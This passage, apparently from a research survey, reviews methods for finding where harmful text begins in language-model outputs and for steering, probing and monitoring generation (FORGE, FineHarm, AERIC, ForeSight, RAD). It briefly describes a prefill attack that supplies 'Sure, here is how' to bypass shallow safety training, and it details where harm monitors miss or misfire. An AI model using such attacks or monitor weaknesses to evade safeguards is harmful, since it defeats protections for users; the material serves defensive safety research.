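With a threshold of 0.5, prefix scanning places the onset at "are", while leave-one-out attribution points to "donkey", two words earlier. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 moves the onset to "you". A system that starts steering only at the onset can no longer change "donkey", but it might still make the sentence harmless by continuing it, as in "What a donkey you are riding". An editor with the finished sentence would replace "donkey".

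Leave-one-out attribution has trouble when a text contains two insults, because removing either one leaves the other, and the score may drop only slightly each time. It also requires the classifier to score broken sentences such as "What a you are". Prefix scanning, by contrast, raises too many alarms, because every prefix is another chance to make a mistake. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured this with a classifier trained on complete responses. Given whole responses, it passed 93% of the harmless ones. Given growing prefixes, it passed only 63%, even though it rejected a response only after about ten alarms with scores above 0.9.

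Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, use both methods to repair a model's weights, so that it stops writing particular toxic continuations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a continuation by greedy decoding, and a classifier scores every prefix. The first score above 0.1 marks the onset.
2. Leave-one-out attribution compares the five tokens that end at the onset and selects the one to repair.
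3. The system tries the 30 most likely tokens at that position, lets the model continue from each, and sorts them into toxic and acceptable choices.
4. An editing method changes the weights so that the model prefers an acceptable choice. The model then writes the whole continuation again, and the system cancels the change if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

The scan then resumes after the repaired position. Hsu and colleagues tried two editing methods on five models of up to three billion parameters, using a few dozen prompts about gender for training. On 1,886 other prompts, average toxicity fell by 71% to 94%, while perplexity rose by at most about 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the same prompts also lowered toxicity, but multiplied perplexity by at least five and ruined the models' language.

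On GPT-2, nine of the 42 training prompts needed a repair. With one editing method, the system made 16 lasting changes for these nine prompts, so some continuations had a second onset after the first was gone. The sample is very small, and the comparison with fine-tuning doesn't show whether repairs at another position would have worked as well. Hsu and colleagues give no distribution of onset positions, so FORGE is better evidence that onsets can be found than of where they usually occur.

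### Onsets in FineHarm

Li, Sheng and colleagues built a dataset, FineHarm, that comes closer to answering that question. It contains about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, and 12,837 of the responses are harmful. Some responses came from WildGuard. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote others, and three moderation services labelled these by majority vote. A language model then split every response into sentences and labelled each one. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it had none.

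FineHarm labels words by a rule that counts every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, and all other words as harmless. If the language model labels "Find the victim's email address" harmful, the rule marks both "email" and "victim" as harmful. An onset in FineHarm is therefore the first noun, verb or adjective of the first harmful sentence. It may fall in the right sentence, but it can't identify the token at which the text becomes harmful.

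Harmful words make up about a third of a harmful response and are spread roughly evenly over its length, but the first one matters most for timing. Li, Wu and colleagues report that the first harmful word falls among the first ten positions in only 1.25% of samples. Since a harmful response in FineHarm averages about 416 words, the first harmful word can come after the tenth position and still be early in the response.

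A monitor that Li, Sheng and colleagues trained on the word labels stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%. But the monitor also receives the prompt as input, and nearly all the harmful responses in FineHarm answer harmful prompts. The prompt alone isn't enough to identify a harmful response, because the dataset also has 6,091 harmless responses to harmful prompts. A dangerous question followed by "Sure, here are the steps" may well be enough. So the early stops probably reflect, in part, the model's agreement to help, before any harmful detail has appeared.

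Li, Sheng and colleagues do not report how often people agree with the labels on individual words. They trained a monitor on each of three labelling schemes, and the part-of-speech rule produced the best one. But they graded the monitors on whole responses, so the result shows that the labels are useful for training but not that they mark the right words.

The selection of responses is another reason for doubt. The researchers collected 29,564 harmless responses and kept 16,245. If the consistency rule accounts for the whole difference, the language model found a harmful sentence in 45% of the responses that were supposed to be harmless. The researchers had instructed it to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences, which may explain the high rate. A sensitive but innocent remark near the start of a harmful response could then make the onset look earlier than it is.

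### What safety training changes

Refusals allow a different kind of measurement, which compares a model before and after safety training. Researchers give both versions the same prompt x and the same beginning of an answer, and calculate how far apart their next-token probabilities are. For position k, the average in *SAVeR²* (2026) is

KL(k) = (1/|D_k|) Σ KL( p_trained(· | x, y_1…y_{k−1}) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_1…y_{k−1}) )

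where the sum runs over the examples in D_k, the set used for that position. The best-known result is in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), by Qi, Panda and colleagues. As *ShallowDefend* (2026) summarises it, the trained model differs from the base model almost only over the first few output tokens.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer to a harmful request begins with either "I", as in "I can't help", or "Sure". The base model gives these words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and safety training changes them to 0.95 and 0.05. The KL divergence at this position is 0.70. Once the answer reads "I can't", the base model gives "help" a probability of 0.90 and the safety-trained model gives it 0.95, with one other word taking the rest. The divergence at this position is only 0.02. The base model is already likely to finish a refusal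 that has begun, so training only has to make it more likely to begin one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical argument about training. If the prefix largely settles what comes next, later positions contribute little to the gradient, which is used to update the weights, so most of the learning happens at the early tokens that begin a refusal. An attacker can exploit the same consistency by supplying "Sure, here is how" as the start of the answer, after which a model trained in this way may continue much as the base model would.

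*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) uses a related measure of divergence and also finds that it declines over the course of the answer. However, the tokens that the base model still favours more than the trained model does are mostly punctuation and formatting. A large divergence at some position can therefore reflect a change of style, so it doesn't prove that harm would have begun there. Position is also hard to separate from wording, since words such as "Sorry" tend to come first. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two by subtracting the average divergence at the positions where a word occurs from the average for the word itself.

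Two newer training methods do not follow this pattern. *SAVeR²* trains a model to reason about safety, and its divergence from the base model on safety prompts stays high throughout the output. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess a request before deciding whether to answer. When the researchers compared versions with and without the safety training, the difference spread over the assessment, peaked near the word that gives the decision, and then faded. Both papers evaluate their own methods, but together they make it unlikely that the first few tokens are special in themselves. The point where the model commits to answering or refusing seems to be what matters, and training can move it.

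For models that reason before they answer, even the first token of the reasoning may matter. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks a refusal signal in the hidden states and finds that it drops around the first generated token on harmful prompts. In a comparison with harmless prompts, one of the two models showed a noticeable drop there too, so the drop alone does not reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

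### Three patterns of onset

These measurements fit at least two patterns, and a third is plausible but poorly documented. In the first pattern, the first few tokens determine whether the model complies or refuses. The per-position comparisons support this for ordinary safety training. The harmful words come later, so a prefix scan may not flag "Sure, here is how" even though those tokens have already determined that the model will comply. Brief steering at the start has a good chance of working in this case, and the experiments that vary which tokens are steered test whether it does.

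However, the decision sometimes comes later in the response. One prompt in FineHarm asks for a sorted list of numbers, a poem about the ocean, instructions for breaking into someone's email and a breakfast recipe. The model sorts the numbers, writes more than a hundred words of verse, condemns hacking, and then writes "However" and gives the instructions. The monitor of Li, Sheng and colleagues often attends to such conjunctions before it stops a text. Steering only the opening could easily miss an answer like this one, but a check at the start of each new sentence or task might catch it.

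The second pattern is a local slip in otherwise acceptable text. GPT-2's unprompted toxicity and the prompts that break off at "full of" are both evidence of it. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) provides more evidence, from experiments in which two older models wrote stories of up to 200 tokens. As nucleus sampling kept more of the distribution, toxicity did not increase until the threshold reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for the other model. Xu, He and colleagues conclude that, after ordinary prompts, toxic tokens are mostly among the unlikely ones. After toxic prompts the trend reversed, because toxic words were among the most likely continuations.

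An unlikely word can turn up at any step, so steering only the opening does little to prevent a harmful one. Selective steering suits this pattern if a signal precedes the word, and a one-shot edit suits it because replacing one phrase may repair the whole text. Dropping more of the unlikely tokens takes less compute than either and needs no toxicity classifier, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it would increase toxicity after a toxic prompt.

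Slow drift is the third pattern. An essay might begin with a remark that the new neighbours are noisy, move on to why they came here, and end with the question of whether the street was happier without them. No single phrase is toxic, but the message of the whole essay is that a group of people should leave. RealToxicityPrompts can't reveal much drift, because its continuations stop after 20 tokens. FineHarm's consistency rule excludes drift by rejecting any harmful response that has no harmful sentence. That rule seems to have removed 1,227 of the 14,064 harmful responses that Li, Sheng and colleagues collected, or about 9%. Some of these may have been drift, and others were probably labelling errors.

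Neither prefix scanning nor removing single words locates harm well in a text that drifts into it gradually. A small change in the threshold could move the onset found by prefix scanning by a whole paragraph, and removing any one word would hardly alter the score. A reader of the finished text has the best evidence but would have to rewrite most of it. To intervene earlier, a system needs a signal that builds up over many tokens. The monitor of Li, Wu and colleagues carries a running estimate of risk from one token to the next, which might provide such a signal, but they train it to rate the first ten tokens of a harmful answer as harmless and the last ten as harmful, with as few changes as possible in between. This training favours detecting a sudden switch to harmful content over a gradual drift.

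## Probing studies: which hidden states predict harmful continuations

When an answer begins with "Sure, here is how", the model's hidden states may be a better predictor of whether harm will follow than the words themselves, because the model has already processed the whole prompt to choose them. Researchers look for this signal with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. A probe that uses only states the model computes anyway while writing is a same-pass monitor, which needs no extra run of the model.

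### How to build a probe

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect hidden states. The model writes answers to many prompts, or reads answers that other models wrote, and the researchers save its hidden states.
2. Label the answers. People or classifiers mark each finished answer as harmful or harmless, or mark the onset of the harm.
3. Choose one or more layers, and the positions at which the probe will read them.
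4. Fit the probe. The simplest kind computes p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) from a hidden state h. Fitting means finding weights w and a constant b that make p high for states with a harmful label and low for the others.
5. Set the alarm threshold on examples kept out of the training, for instance so that at most 10% of harmless answers raise an alarm.
6. Test the probe on new kinds of harm. A probe trained only on answers about weapons may have learned to recognise weapons, and more answers about weapons would not expose the mistake.

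The labels in step 2 determine what the probe learns to predict. Take an answer of 100 tokens in which the harm begins at token 40:

| Meaning of a positive label | Tokens with a positive label |
|---|---|
| The text so far is harmful | 40 to 100 |
| Harm begins within the next 16 tokens | 24 to 40 |
| The finished answer will be harmful | 1 to 100 |

A probe trained on the first label detects harm only after it has appeared, which is too late unless the system can delete text. A probe trained on the second label gives some warning, but training it requires knowing where the harm begins, which FineHarm's labels mark only roughly.

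The third label doesn't require identifying an onset. If harmless outputs count as 1 and harmful ones as 0, the ideal probe for this label would output one minus the value function. Even an ideal probe can't be certain, because sampling is random. Suppose a model is equally likely to sample "I" as its first token and refuse, or "Sure" and comply. Before that token, the best forecast is a 50% chance of compliance. Immediately afterwards, a much better forecast is possible.

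### The three scores of AERIC

*AERIC* (2026) describes a same-pass monitor for harm that no single phrase gives away, such as a friendly reply that encourages someone to hurt themselves. It reads one layer, the eighth from the end, and compresses the hidden state at step t to 128 numbers, h̃_t. From these it computes two of its three scores:

f_t = w_f · h̃_t + b_f

c_t = w_c · h̃_t + b_c

The hazard score f_t should be high when harm will begin within 16 tokens. The developers trained it on 1,024 responses from FineHarm. The support score c_t should be high when the answer is safe, supportive or calming, even if its subject is upsetting. Its positive examples are safe advice and harmless answers to harmful prompts, and its negative examples are text from shortly before or after harm begins.

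The third score, r_t, compares the current state with a summary p of the prompt's hidden states:

r_t = w_r · (h_t − p) + b_r

To train it, the developers paired safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, taken from dialogues that Anthropic had published. The training loss for a pair is

max( 0, 1 − r(unsafe) + r(safe) )

which reaches zero once the unsafe answer scores at least one point more than the safe one. Since both answers have the same prompt, the score can't succeed by recognising dangerous topics.

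AERIC then combines the three scores and smooths the result over time:

g_t = f_t − α c_t + β r_t

m_t = 0.3 g_t + 0.7 m_{t−1}

It raises an alarm when m_t reaches a threshold τ. Suppose α and β are both 1. A gentle answer to a desperate message might have f = 2, c = 2 and r = 0.5, which gives a raw score g of 0.5 because the support score cancels the hazard score. An answer that encourages self-harm might have f = 2, c = −0.5 and r = 0.5, so g is 3. The developers used a threshold of about 1.39 for Qwen3-8B. If m starts at zero, the first such token raises it to 0.9 and the second to 1.53, which sets off the alarm. If g instead drops to zero after the first token, m falls to 0.63 and there is no alarm. Smoothing prevents a false alarm over one odd token, but it also makes the alarm slightly later.

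Each score has 128 weights and a constant, so training adjusts only 387 numbers. AERIC also stores a fixed projection and statistics for scaling. For Qwen3-8B, this comes to about 1.6 million numbers in all, which is still tiny compared with the model's eight billion parameters.

### How accurate AERIC is

The main measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *AERIC* reports it on two sets of existing answers, DiaSafety (1,094 chatbot replies that are often harmful only in context) and Harmful Advice (550 answers). The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

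| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 (0.688–0.747) | 0.829 (0.786–0.869) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 (0.659–0.712) | 0.678 (0.657–0.701) |

Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B is a separate four-billion-parameter model that checks text token by token, and WildGuard-7B judges complete answers. AERIC has the highest AUROC on both sets, but its intervals overlap with those of Qwen3Guard. On a second measure, which depends more on how many of the top-ranked answers are harmful, Qwen3Guard was slightly ahead of the Qwen3-8B version of AERIC on DiaSafety, at 0.641 to 0.634. These results better support the claim that AERIC performs as well as a much larger monitor than the claim that it performs better.

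An AUROC of 0.714 is modest, since the harmless answer gets the higher score in 29% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer. If the scores of harmful and harmless answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of harmless answers catches only about 31% of harmful ones. Among 1,000 answers of which 20 are harmful, it would give 6 correct alarms and 98 false ones. With an AUROC of 0.858, a threshold set the same way would catch about 12 of the 20, with as many false alarms. A developer could hardly justify stopping an answer on this evidence, though a mild correction might be acceptable.

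These AUROC values also don't measure early detection of harm. The developers calculated them from the smoothed score after the last token of each answer, when most of any harmful text has already been on the screen for some time. The last ten tokens account for 97% of the weight in that score.

This may also explain part of the gain from the support score. The hazard score alone had an AUROC of 0.684 on DiaSafety and 0.687 on Harmful Advice. Adding the support score raised these to 0.699 and 0.843, and adding the comparison with the prompt raised them further to 0.714 and 0.858. *AERIC* attributes the support score's large gain on Harmful Advice to firm but appropriate advice, which the hazard score wrongly flags as harmful. But the hazard label is negative again once the harm has begun, so a good hazard score should fall before the end of a harmful answer. The support score is more useful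 at the last token because it distinguishes text after the onset of harm from safe text.

### Alarms within 64 tokens

A second AERIC experiment tests early warning more directly. The models answered 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 584 from SocialHarmBench, and the experiment measured how many answers each monitor flagged within a given number of tokens.

| Requests and answering model | AERIC, 8 tokens | AERIC, 64 tokens | Qwen3Guard, 64 tokens |
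|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B | 34.4% | 46.6% | 32.8% |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 7.2% |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B | 67.6% | 73.6% | 29.6% |

The comparison favours AERIC because its developers set its threshold to flag 10% of safe answers in held-out FineHarm data, whereas Qwen3Guard used its built-in decision rule. Qwen3Guard would probably also have caught more harmful answers at a more sensitive setting. The system prompt also told the models to answer directly without refusing, so the test included fewer refusals than normal use, and refusals are the responses a monitor most needs to distinguish from compliance.

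The percentages also count flagged requests, whether or not the answers were harmful, so flagging a request counts as a success even if the answer was harmless, and not flagging it counts as a failure. The test had no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms AERIC would raise on this sort of text.

On HarmBench with Qwen3-8B, nearly nine in ten of AERIC's alarms occur in the first eight tokens. Alarms this early may reflect the harmful request, or the model's agreement to help, more than harm that is about to begin. AERIC flagged 90% of harmful answers within 16 tokens in the FineHarm data used to set its threshold, but only 59% on HarmBench, so the threshold did not transfer perfectly to new requests.

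### Predicting from the first token

If the first few tokens often determine whether a model complies, a probe might need only one of them. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the hidden states right after the first generated token to try to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answer prompts from five safety benchmarks, had three larger models judge every complete answer, and kept only the answers on which all three judges agreed.

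Their method assumes that most of the numbers in a hidden state are irrelevant to safety:

1. For each layer, they fit a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, which pushes many weights towards zero.
2. They rank the dimensions by the size of their weights and keep the smallest set that accounts for 35% of the total.
3. They group dimensions that rise and fall together across the training examples, and replace each group by its average.
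4. They weight each layer by how well its classifier did on held-out data, join the layers together, and train a small neural network on the result.

On one benchmark, this reduced the numbers per answer from 92,160 to 648. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.1%, or four more correct answers in a test set of 86.

Wang, Wei and colleagues compare detectors mainly by F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms:

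F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + misses + false alarms)

They calculate it once for harmful and once for harmless answers, then average the two. ForeSight averages 73 over the five benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B and 77 with Qwen3-8B.

The figures for Qwen3-8B are based on very few harmful answers. On HarmEval, the judges unanimously called only 9 of 467 answers harmful. The reported scores are consistent with a test set of 94 answers in which ForeSight caught the only harmful one and raised one false alarm, for an F1 of 83. If it had missed the harmful answer and raised no false alarm, its accuracy would still have been 98.9%, but its F1 would have been about 50.

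ForeSight's lead over Latent Guard, a simpler detector that also reads hidden states, looks too large. For Latent Guard with Qwen3-8B, the reported accuracies and F1 scores are consistent only if F1 was calculated for harmful answers alone, which gives a much lower score when such answers are rare. Averaging F1 the same way for both detectors reduces ForeSight's lead from 28 points to about 5 and puts Latent Guard slightly ahead on the WildJailbreak benchmark. The first token's hidden state still predicts the outcome fairly well, but ForeSight's elaborate selection of dimensions seems to matter less than the published table suggests.

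ForeSight does worse on unfamiliar prompts. When Wang, Wei and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, the average F1 fell to 52 with Llama-3.1-8B and 63 with Qwen3-8B. Its typical mistakes include flagging a dangerous request that the model goes on to refuse, and missing harmful content that comes with warnings or is presented as role-play.

### What hidden states add to the visible text

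A model's hidden states are a natural place to look for signs of what it will do next, because they reflect its training and it uses them to choose the next token. They add no information beyond the model and the text so far, since anyone with both could recompute them. But a separate monitor that reads only the text has to predict another model's behaviour from the words alone. It may correctly classify a question as dangerous and still fail to predict whether this particular model tends to refuse it.

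A separate monitor can nevertheless do very well on familiar material. The Streaming Content Monitor of Li, Sheng and colleagues stopped half of FineHarm's harmful responses within their first 10%. It is a language model of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that reads the prompt and each new token. It has its own hidden states but no access to those of the model writing the response.

During training, the monitor scores the complete response as well as each token. An additional loss enforces a simple rule: if the response is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful. With c as the score of the response and m as the highest score of any token, the probability that the rule holds is

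1 − c + c · m

If the monitor gives the response a score of 0.9 but no token more than 0.2, the probability is 0.28 and the loss is large. Raising one token's score to 0.95 increases the probability to 0.96. The loss therefore lets the end of a response influence the scores of its earlier tokens. Adding this loss raised the average F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor from 92.5 to 97.9, but the gain was only about one point at the other two sizes.

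The monitor stops generation after flagging k tokens. As k rises from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that are correct rises from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught falls from 99% to 91%. With the best k, all three sizes reach an F1 above 95 after processing an average of 18% of a harmful response, or about 75 words of a typical one. The monitor must process a harmless response to the end before it can classify it as harmless.

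These scores are much higher than AERIC's or ForeSight's, but the tests are very different. Li, Sheng and colleagues tested on responses from the same sources as their training data, labelled by the same procedure, after removing responses with conflicting labels. AERIC was trained on FineHarm and then tested on subtler harm of another kind, so lower scores are expected.

Wang, Wei and colleagues come closer to directly comparing text with hidden states. The best text-only monitor they tested, an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, read the first ten tokens and had an average F1 of 62 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 55 on Qwen3-8B's. ForeSight scored 73 and 77 using only the hidden state after one token.

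However, ForeSight was trained on the same benchmarks and Qwen3Guard was not. It is also unclear what input the text monitors received. The paper describes it as the prompt plus ten tokens, but the monitors' printed instructions describe it as a short opening without the prompt, and tell them to answer "harmless" when in doubt. Another text classifier was trained on the same labels as ForeSight, but it received only the ten tokens. A monitor given "Here are some ways to" without the question can't be expected to do well. Hidden states also reflect the prompt, so some of ForeSight's advantage may come from having information about the user's request.

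A fair test would train two monitors on the same labels and give both the full prompt and the same number of tokens, but give only one access to the writing model's hidden states. Until someone runs this test, the best argument for same-pass monitors is that they achieve comparable accuracy with very little extra computation.

### Harmfulness and refusal

To predict a harmful continuation, a probe must detect whether the model will refuse as well as whether the prompt is dangerous. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the signals for harmfulness and refusal are strongest at different token positions. They studied three chat models that use a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark the start of the model's turn. When they removed these tokens, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from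 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. The models seem to finish computing whether to refuse only after the request has ended.

The researchers then compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last of the added tokens. For each position they averaged the states of harmful requests that the model refused, and those of harmless requests that it accepted. They placed any other request by the difference

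s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The informative cases are the model's mistakes, such as refusing a harmless request like "How do I kill the lights in my room?" At the last token of the request, the hidden states of wrongly refused harmless requests mostly resembled those of other harmless requests, and the states of wrongly accepted harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token added after the request, the states instead grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. In Llama 2, this switch appeared only in the later layers.

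Subtracting one average from the other at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%.

To separate the two effects, Zhao, Huang and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right reply is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", so the model now treated the request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but it concerns the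 harmfulness of the request, not of the answer.

The distinction helps to explain ForeSight's false alarms over refused requests. A probe that has mainly learned to detect harmful requests will flag them whether or not the model answers. A probe for refusal isn't enough either, because the lack of a refusal is a poor sign of harm when most requests are innocent. Predicting a harmful answer requires information about both the request and the refusal. AERIC's support score, trained on harmless answers to harmful prompts, is one way to combine them.

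Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction stays much the same. A probe trained on one category may therefore miss others, which fits ForeSight's weaker results on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### Directions that predict and directions that cause

A hidden-state direction can predict harmful text without causing it. In RealToxicityPrompts, some innocuous prompts led every model tested to produce very toxic text, and many of these prompts contained an opening quotation mark. A probe trained on such data might well learn to detect quotations. Steering against that direction could then remove the quotation marks without removing the insults.

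Researchers can test whether a direction in the hidden state influences harm by pushing the state along it and comparing the result with a random push. Wang, Wei and colleagues did this at the first token, so their test was a form of brief initial steering. The share of answers judged harmful was 79.3% without steering, 70.0% after a push against ForeSight's risk direction and 74.4% after a push in a random direction. A push towards more risk gave 81.5%. This is the order one would expect if the direction has some influence on harm, but the random push achieved about half of the reduction.

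They also tried choosing a different first token whenever ForeSight predicted harm. Of 25 prompts that had led to harmful answers, 17 now led to safe ones. Another random attempt might have been safe anyway, so the experiment would need a control group that draws new first tokens without using the probe.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, therefore look for directions that directly raise the probability of toxic words instead of using probes. They let a model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and use leave-one-out attribution to find the words responsible. A word counts as toxic if removing it lowers the score by at least 0.5. With the invented scores given earlier, only "donkey" would qualify in "What a donkey you are".

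For each toxic word y they then calculate the gradient of its log probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the last layer's hidden state makes the word more likely fastest. If W_i is the vector by which the model turns a hidden state into the logit of token i, the gradient is

W_y − Σ_i p(i) W_i

or, for "donkey", the vector of "donkey" minus the average vector of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. There is no doubt that this direction affects the word's probability, because it comes from the same formula that produces the probability. However, it concerns one word at a time, and a model that can no longer write "donkey" may find a politer insult.

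Thousands of toxic words give thousands of gradients, many of them similar. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds a smaller set of perpendicular directions that accounts for most of them. Singh and colleagues keep 1,024 and call the space they span the toxic subspace. At every decoding step they then replace the hidden state h by

h − β P h

where P h is the part of h that lies in the subspace. If h were (3, 4), the toxic subspace were the first axis, and β were 0.5, the new state would be (1.5, 4).

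| Model | Average toxicity, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4% → 31.4% | 7.7 → 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 39.3% → 25.9% | 9.0 → 12.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9% → 36.2% | 13.4 → 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3% → 53.9% | 30.0 → 30.2 |

Steering reduces toxicity substantially on the three larger models, but it also raises perplexity. On Mistral-7B, toxicity kept falling as β increased, while perplexity rose sharply once β reached about 0.7. Text with low toxicity can still be badly written. One steered continuation of an abusive prompt had a toxicity score of 0.0007 and ended by repeating "I'm a writer" three times, though the unsteered model also repeated itself.

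GPT-2 Medium's hidden states have only 1,024 dimensions, so a subspace of 1,024 directions is the whole space. With the β of 0.1 used for this model, the method shrinks every hidden state by 10%, which leaves the ranking of the next tokens unchanged. This is a simpler explanation of the result than Singh and colleagues' suggestion that the model is too small for this kind of control. The result therefore doesn't show whether small models have a toxic subspace.

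Prediction can still be useful for deciding when to intervene. In another version, Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict whether the next token would be toxic, and removed the toxic part of the hidden state only when the prediction was positive. On Mistral-7B, this gave lower toxicity (28.6%) and lower perplexity (8.6 instead of 9.2) than intervening at every step. The probe doesn't need to find the cause of toxicity here, because the gradients supply the direction. The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which should rarely trigger the probe, so the improvement is weak evidence about the quality of the text in which the system did intervene.

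*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a causal criterion to attention heads, the parts of each layer that compare queries with keys in parallel. An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), trains a probe on every head and steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. But a probe on a head that responds to heated arguments would be accurate even if toxicity arose elsewhere in the model.

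CausalDetox instead ranks heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that a text would be toxic if a feature were present and would not be toxic if it were absent. If 20 of 100 texts are toxic whatever the head does, 50 are harmless whatever it does, and 30 are toxic only when the head is active, the probability is 0.3. For the head that merely responds to arguments, it could be zero.

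Nobody can observe the same text with and without the feature in ordinary data, so Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They compress the activity of all heads into 32 numbers, which are meant to represent shared influences such as topic and style. A linear model then predicts toxicity from these numbers and one head's output, and the head scores highly if its output contributes a lot to the prediction. This method is close to an ordinary probe with added controls. If the 32 numbers miss some shared influence, a head whose output is only correlated with toxicity can still rank highly.

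Wang, Chen and colleagues do not claim to have fully identified the causes inside the model. They use the score to choose heads, and check the choice by switching heads off. They then steer the chosen heads much as ITI does, by adding the average difference between a head's outputs for non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. A second version computes this difference only from the examples most similar to the current input, since a slur and a veiled insinuation may need different corrections. The reported reduction in toxicity is at most 5.34% greater than with earlier methods, which is a small gain.

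## Experiments that intervene at every token

Researchers were already steering every token in 2020, and the biggest change since then has been the source of the steering signal. Early methods relied on extra classifiers or language models, while several recent ones use the hidden states of the model generating the text. Most of the experiments use RealToxicityPrompts, but comparing their results is often misleading because sampling settings and versions of Perspective differ.

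### From gradients to reward models

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) uses a small linear classifier to score the text so far, and the gradient of that score to shift the model's hidden states towards lower toxicity. It then runs the model again to get new next-token probabilities. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, count two forward passes and one backward pass of the model for every token PPLM generates.

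GeDi reweights the next-token probabilities without changing the hidden states. Auxiliary language models estimate how probable each continuation would be in toxic and in nontoxic text, and GeDi uses Bayes' rule to convert the two estimates into the probability that the text is nontoxic. If a continuation is four times as probable in nontoxic text as in toxic text, and both kinds of text are equally common, that probability is 0.8.

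*DExperts* (2021) also uses two auxiliary models, an "expert" that its developers trained on nontoxic text and an "anti-expert" that they trained on toxic text. The new probabilities are

softmax( z + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. A word that both auxiliary models find equally likely keeps its logit, however common or rare it is. Suppose the prefix is "You are such a", only three words are possible, and α is 1:

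| Token | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| donkey | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 50.6% | 6.3% |
| darling | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 30.7% | 76.6% |
| puzzle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.6% | 17.1% |

The insult's probability falls almost to zero, but nearly all of it goes to "darling". With α = 2, "puzzle" falls to 7.6%, even though the expert and anti-expert give it equal probability. An ideal filter would keep the two harmless words in their original proportion of about 5 to 3. DExperts instead favors whatever the expert writes more often than the anti-expert, and some of that difference may be style rather than civility.

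RAD, the method of Deng and Raffel, replaces the two auxiliary language models with one reward model. At each step it takes the k most likely tokens, appends each one to the prefix in turn, and has the reward model give every resulting text a score ρ between 0 and 1. The new probabilities are

softmax( z + β ρ )

over those k tokens. This is the same form as the rule of Mudgal and colleagues, with the reward in place of the value function. The reward model is a copy of GPT-2 Small that Deng and Raffel trained on two million online comments with toxicity labels from human annotators. It learns to predict the label of the whole comment from every prefix, and its training loss is

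Σ_t t (ρ_t − label)² / Σ_t t

so an error at the tenth token counts ten times as much as an error at the first. Because the early prefixes count too, the model has some ability to look ahead. However, what it learns is how people's comments with a given beginning tend to turn out, whereas the exact rule requires the average over the texts that the steered model itself would write.

Deng and Raffel tested RAD on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 nontoxic prompts and the benchmark's usual number and length of continuations. With k = 20 and β = 100, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.384 to 0.148, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.7. Raising β to 300 lowered toxicity to 0.099 but raised perplexity to 20.0. PPLM's expected maximum toxicity on the same benchmark was 0.376, barely below the unsteered model's.

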